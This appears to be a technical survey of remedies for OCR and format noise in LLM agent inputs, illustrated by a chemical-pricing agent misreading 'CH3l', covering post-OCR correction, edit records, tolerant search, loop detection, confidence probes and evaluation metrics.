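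Using a language model to correct a digitization pipeline's output can make the text worse, as it did for every pipeline in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026). One model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to its Spanish equivalent, "poseedores". Other models corrected errors that did not exist or added their own comments.

The same tendency could cause a serious mistake in a chemical order. A model corrects text partly by what usually appears in similar contexts, so it may replace a rare but correct name with a common one. Trimethylamine and triethylamine differ by one letter, and triethylamine is the more familiar laboratory base. If the model changes the first to the second, the agent will probably price the wrong product without detecting the error.

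Damaged names are hard to repair. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (Bhandari and Harit, 2026) tested 11 models on 20,000 Hindi and Marathi sentences that had been turned into images and run through Tesseract. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, lowered the word error rate from 36.1 to 16.2 percent in Hindi and from 35.1 to 23.4 percent in Marathi. But in one Marathi sentence full of names, it restored none of the names and damaged other words, raising the error rate from 30 to 40 percent.

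The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reduced word errors in Hindi by 9 percent but increased character errors by 49 percent. It corrected some words but replaced others with fluent words that were further from the original than the OCR output was.

Bhandari and Harit chose worked examples for the prompt whose OCR text shared three-character sequences with the damaged sentence, because sentences on unrelated subjects can contain the same misreading. For models with at least eight billion parameters, this lowered the Hindi word error rate by 2.8 to 4.0 points more than random examples did. For chemical orders, the examples could be other formulas in which the OCR program had confused I, l and 1.

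Cleaner text doesn't always lead to much better answers. Konstantinidis and colleagues also built a question-answering system on 500,000 newspaper segments and asked it 384 questions. With ten passages per question, correcting the text raised the full system's score for correct answers from 63.6 to 65.9 percent. In a simpler version with 25 passages, the score fell from 64.8 to 63.8 percent. The system used Apple Vision's output and a fast, cheap correction model. That pairing had lowered the CER only from 3.66 to 2.94 percent, so a large effect was unlikely. The answering model can also cope with many of the remaining errors, which is harder for an agent that has to match a name in a catalogue.

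### Keeping the original and a record of edits

A correction does less harm if it can be rejected. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) describes a method in which one language model rewrites the text and a separate filter then accepts or rejects each block of changed characters. The filter needs only the finished rewrite, so it works with any model. An older method described in the same paper makes the model favor characters that resemble the OCR output while it rewrites the text. That method made fewer lines worse, but it requires access to the model's token selection.

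A filter of this kind could accept a change from l to I, a common misreading, and reject "poseedores" as a correction of "possessores", because no OCR program would misread the first as the second. But it couldn't rely on resemblance alone, because trimethylamine and triethylamine also look alike.

Guo and Wei propose keeping the original text and storing every correction as a separate record. One of their examples concerns "Madifon", in which the f is probably a misread long s:

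| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Position | Characters 1284 to 1291 of the original |
| Original text | Madifon |
| New text | Madison |
| Type of edit | Substitution |
| Source | Language model |
| Confidence | 0.74 |
| Review status | Unreviewed |

All positions refer to the original text, so a later program can undo one edit without disturbing the others, or apply only the edits judged reliable. In Guo and Wei's pilot, applying every correction changed 176 of the names that a name-finding program extracted. Applying only the edits with a confidence of at least 0.70 changed 121, and applying only the edits that a person had approved changed 74.

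These numbers measure how much the corrections changed the results, not how many of the changes were mistakes. Stricter filtering also removed some names that correction had made readable. The confidence scores come from different tools and aren't calibrated, so a threshold of 0.70 may mean different things in different systems.

A purchasing agent should receive both the corrected formula and the original OCR text, for example "CH3I (OCR text: CH3l)". If the corrected formula conflicts with the rest of the order, the agent can go back to the OCR text.

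### Reading the page image directly

A vision-language model can read the page without a separate OCR step. This may preserve information that plain text loses, such as crossed-out words or the columns of a table.

The evidence on using vision-language models to read documents is mixed and changes quickly. *Reading Between the Lines* cites studies from 2024 in which language models given OCR text did much better than vision-language models that read the image. In the 2026 test with degraded scans, however, a vision-language model's reading led to far better results than Tesseract's. Bhandari and Harit also cite Greif and colleagues' work on old German print, where prompts that included the page image brought the CER below 1 percent.

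The new danger is that a model will invent fluent text, such as the false names in the Uruguayan archive. One possible safeguard, which still needs testing, is to have a traditional OCR program and a vision-language model read the page separately and compare the results. If one outputs CH3l and the other CH3I, the agent can flag the last character as doubtful. Agreement would be less informative, because both could misread a faded 3 as an 8.

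### Converting the input to a fixed format

A schema is a fixed set of labeled fields, such as name, role, amount and molecular weight. Converting prose to a schema helps agents work out which amount belongs to which chemical. If the conversion also repaired every corrupted character, ChemCost's agents would at best match their results on clean inputs.

Real conversion will achieve less, because the converter can attach an amount to the wrong chemical and may invent a value when a field is mandatory. It should therefore copy the words that support each value and leave the field empty if there are none. A program can then check that the numbers are consistent, for instance that each mass equals the amount times the molecular weight.

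The strongest test of conversion comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, who had found that commercial services often reached different decisions when the same record arrived in different file formats. They tried two remedies on the medical exam and the patient records. In voting, the service processed the same file three times and the majority decision counted. In format routing, a program first converted every file to the format that had worked best for that service and task in earlier tests. The table shows how far each remedy reduced the share of cases with inconsistent decisions, in percentage points:

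| Service | Medical exam: voting | Medical exam: routing | Patient records: voting | Patient records: routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.8 | 65.2 | 13.7 | 29.3 |
| Anthropic | 21.7 | 76.7 | 10.9 | 44.5 |
| Google | 4.9 | 17.4 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Alibaba | −4.3 | 41.9 | −1.6 | 57.2 |

Routing reduced inconsistency by an average of 44.21 points. The paper's abstract calls this "up to" 44.21 percent, but the reduction was larger for some services. The published average for voting is 7.08 points, which seems to treat Alibaba's −4.27 as positive. With the minus sign, the average is 6.0.

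Before either remedy, about 44 percent of these cases had inconsistent decisions, so routing removed nearly all the inconsistency. This is not very surprising, because the four versions of a record differ little once they are all in the same format. Converting everything to CSV, the worst format for several services, would also have made the decisions consistent, but many of them would have been wrong.

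Accuracy is the more convincing measure. OpenAI's service judged 69.93 percent of the patient records correctly when they were in CSV files and 98.67 percent after they were converted to Markdown. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 22 to 36 percentage points.

Voting helped less because it corrects only errors that vary from run to run. If each run is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong with probability

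$$3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

If each run has an error rate $e$ of 0.2 and errors are independent, a majority vote over three runs has an error rate of about 0.10, half that of a single run. Voting makes things worse when $e$ is 0.8, because the error rate rises to about 0.90. If a file format causes the service to make the same error on every run, all three runs produce the same wrong decision.

The same reasoning applies to missing answers. If an agent stops without answering by chance in half of its runs, the probability that three independent runs all stop is one in eight. But if the search for "CH3l" can never succeed, the agent may well stop every time, and the three runs use three times the compute.

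Routing has limits too. The best format differs between services. On the patient records, Anthropic's service did best with JSON and Google's with Markdown, and an update could change either result. The researchers also created all four versions from the same clean record, so they didn't test the conversion of damaged input. A scanned table that has lost its columns may not convert correctly, and changing the format won't turn CH3l back into CH3I.

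### A tolerant search for "CH3l"

When an exact search finds nothing, a tolerant search tool could return similar names, ranked by how likely each is to produce the damaged text. Replacing a character with one that looks like it would count as a smaller difference than replacing it with one that doesn't. The agent would then check the candidates against other information in the order. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* reports no test of this proposal.

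Suppose the order asks for "CH3l". At least two real chemicals are one error away:

| Candidate | Error that would produce "CH3l" | Molecular weight (g/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| CH3I (iodomethane) | Capital i misread as lowercase L | 141.94 |
| CH3Cl (chloromethane) | Letter C missing | 50.49 |

If the order gives a molecular weight of 141.94, the agent can accept CH3I and report how it read the name. If the weight is missing, the order may still contain it indirectly. For example, 170 mg for 1.2 mmol gives

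$$\frac{170\ \text{mg}}{1.2\ \text{mmol}} = 141.7\ \text{g/mol},$$

which fits iodomethane and rules out chloromethane.

The reaction itself is a weaker check, because both chemicals can add the methyl group that turns phenol into anisole. A chemist would still guess iodomethane, since chloromethane is a gas and awkward to handle in a small reaction.

ChemCost's name search already returned molecular weights with its candidates, so the agents could have run the weight check whenever the search returned matches for a damaged name.

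Tolerant search creates its own errors because many real names resemble each other. A search for triethylamine might also return trimethylamine, so exact matches should come first. The agent should still check their weights, because an order that says FeCl2 but gives the weight of FeCl3 would exactly match the wrong product. Weight can't distinguish isomers, such as the three bromotoluenes, and OCR may also have damaged the weight. If no candidate fits, the agent should ask or decline rather than take the first name on the list.

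### Keeping the agent from stalling

Developers don't always set an effective step limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examined 6,549 agent projects and found 68 failures in which a loop had no strong limit. One program, for example, kept asking the model for a plan until it received one it could parse. But a limit only caps how long a loop runs, and the task still ends without an answer.

Warning the agent before it reaches its step limit can work better. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested this on 217 video questions chosen because they tended to cause loops. The warnings began once an agent had used 65 percent of its steps. With them, the number of runs that gave no answer fell from 32 (14.7 percent) to zero, accuracy rose from 35.0 to 43.8 percent, and average token use fell by about 12 percent.

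Missing answers fell by 32, but correct answers rose by only about 19, so some of the new answers were probably wrong. In a task where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one, the warning should also remind the agent that it may decline to answer.

Other systems detect repeated tool calls. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short code and compares it with the codes of the last 20 calls, so it detects a loop within three repetitions. The system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) issues a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run after eight if they keep failing. In *ToolMATH* (2026), the system returns the stored result of a repeated call and eventually tells the model to move on or answer.

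Some evidence suggests that reminders help. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for analyzing DNA sequencing data, reports that reminders ended 12 of 14 loops. All 14 loops occurred in only six sessions, so the success rate is uncertain.

A detector that compares searches exactly would miss an agent that searches for "CH3l", then "CH3-l", then "methyl l". A better detector for this task might count searches that return no new candidate, whatever their wording. It should still allow a retry after a timeout, because the same call may then succeed.

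Loop detection would also not prevent most of ChemCost's missing answers, since only about a fifth of them seem to have come from exhausted budgets. Many runs stopped with neither a price nor a refusal. The program that runs the agent could check the final response for a valid price or a reason for declining, and prompt the agent once more if it finds neither. Similarly, if the model makes no tool call after a tool has failed, the coding system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* identifies the type of error and prompts the model again, up to three times in a row. Pressing an agent to finish could, however, lead it to guess.

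When the order doesn't contain enough information, the agent needs to be able to ask a specific question, such as "Does CH3l mean iodomethane (CH3I) or chloromethane (CH3Cl)?"

### Checking the answer before releasing it

A system can run a final check and withhold an answer that is probably wrong. *Reading Between the Lines* tested such a check on two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered questions about text in images and videos. The researchers trained small classifiers (probes) to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. In their best method, they trained one probe per layer, kept the five that did best on separate validation data, and combined their predictions by vote.

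The simplest alternative, telling the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain, had almost no effect on Qwen, which kept answering everything. Its decisions about whether to answer were right only 42.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent with the probes.

The published scores also show that the probes cause the model to withhold some correct answers. On one large OCR test, Qwen would have been right on about 44 percent of the questions if it had answered them all. With the probes, it answered about 41 percent of the questions and was right on 78 percent of those, but it withheld a correct answer on about 12 percent of all the questions.

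The probes responded to damage they hadn't seen in training. The researchers covered text with white boxes, added noise to images, asked about text that wasn't there, or made the model begin its answer with a phrase expressing doubt. Across these conditions, 82.5 percent of the decisions were right. That figure could overstate how well the probes work if most of the answers were wrong, because a system that always abstained would then also score well.

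The probes carried over less well to new kinds of questions. Qwen's probes scored 76.3 percent on a test of charts, maps and web pages after training on the same kind of material, but averaged 53.7 percent on the other three tests. Probes trained on the most varied test scored 66.8 percent on other tests. Asking the model the same question five times and comparing the answers needs no training and generally transferred better, but it takes more computation.

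Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't normally give to customers who use a model over the internet. And probes can't detect a plausible error already in the text the model received, such as FeCl2 in place of FeCl3.

### Training agents on noisy input

Developers can also train agents to recover from bad input. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) presents NoisyAgent, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in noisy environments, following a planned schedule. The trained agents did better on both noisy and ordinary tests.

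*AgentRobustBench* (2026) offers a test built from 199 tool-use tasks and a training recipe with randomized noise. The changes it introduces include typing errors, reworded requests, misleading tools that resemble the right one, and a first tool call that times out. An agent trained on typing errors may not handle OCR errors, because typing errors depend on which keys are close together and OCR errors depend on which characters look alike.

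If every training task has a recoverable answer, the agent may learn to give one even when the input has lost the necessary information. Training should therefore include some inputs that can't be repaired, and reward the agent for responding to them by asking for the missing information or declining to answer.

### Measuring whether a remedy works

A fair test uses the same tasks in four conditions: clean and damaged input, each with and without the remedy. The clean input matters because a correction model may harm text that was already right. If $C$ is accuracy on clean input without the remedy, and $D_0$ and $D_1$ are accuracy on damaged input without and with it, the share of the loss that the remedy recovers is

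$$\frac{D_1 - D_0}{C - D_0}.$$

In ChemCost, accuracy averaged 29.1 percent on clean descriptions ($C$) and 15.5 percent on descriptions with format noise ($D_0$). A remedy that raised accuracy on the noisy descriptions to 22.3 percent would recover half the loss. If it also raised accuracy on the clean ones by the same 6.8 points, it would be a general improvement rather than one specific to noise.

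Researchers should count wrong and missing answers separately. The following numbers are invented, and they describe 200 damaged orders before and after the introduction of a tolerant search with no weight check. The points use the earlier purchasing example, in which a correct price gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 4 and a missing one costs 1:

| | Right | Wrong | Missing | Accuracy (%) | Points | Total cost | Cost per solved order |
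|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict search | 60 | 20 | 120 | 30 | −140 | $40 | $0.67 |
| Tolerant search | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50 | −180 | $50 | $0.50 |

The laboratory is worse off because 40 more orders have a wrong price, even though accuracy rises by 20 points, abstention falls by two-thirds and each solved order costs less.

The log should also record why each answer is missing: a refusal, a question, a null answer, an exhausted budget, an unfinished response or a technical fault. A step warning can help with an exhausted budget but not with a crash. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting whether the agent noticed the altered input and how much effort it took to recover, along with its success rate. For an order containing "CH3l", the log should show whether the agent questioned the name, which candidates it considered and why it accepted one.

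The cost per solved task should be the total cost of all runs divided by the number of correct answers. Counting only successful runs would leave out the money spent on loops and abandoned attempts. The total should also include OCR correction, any repeated runs for voting, and the time people spend answering the agent's questions.
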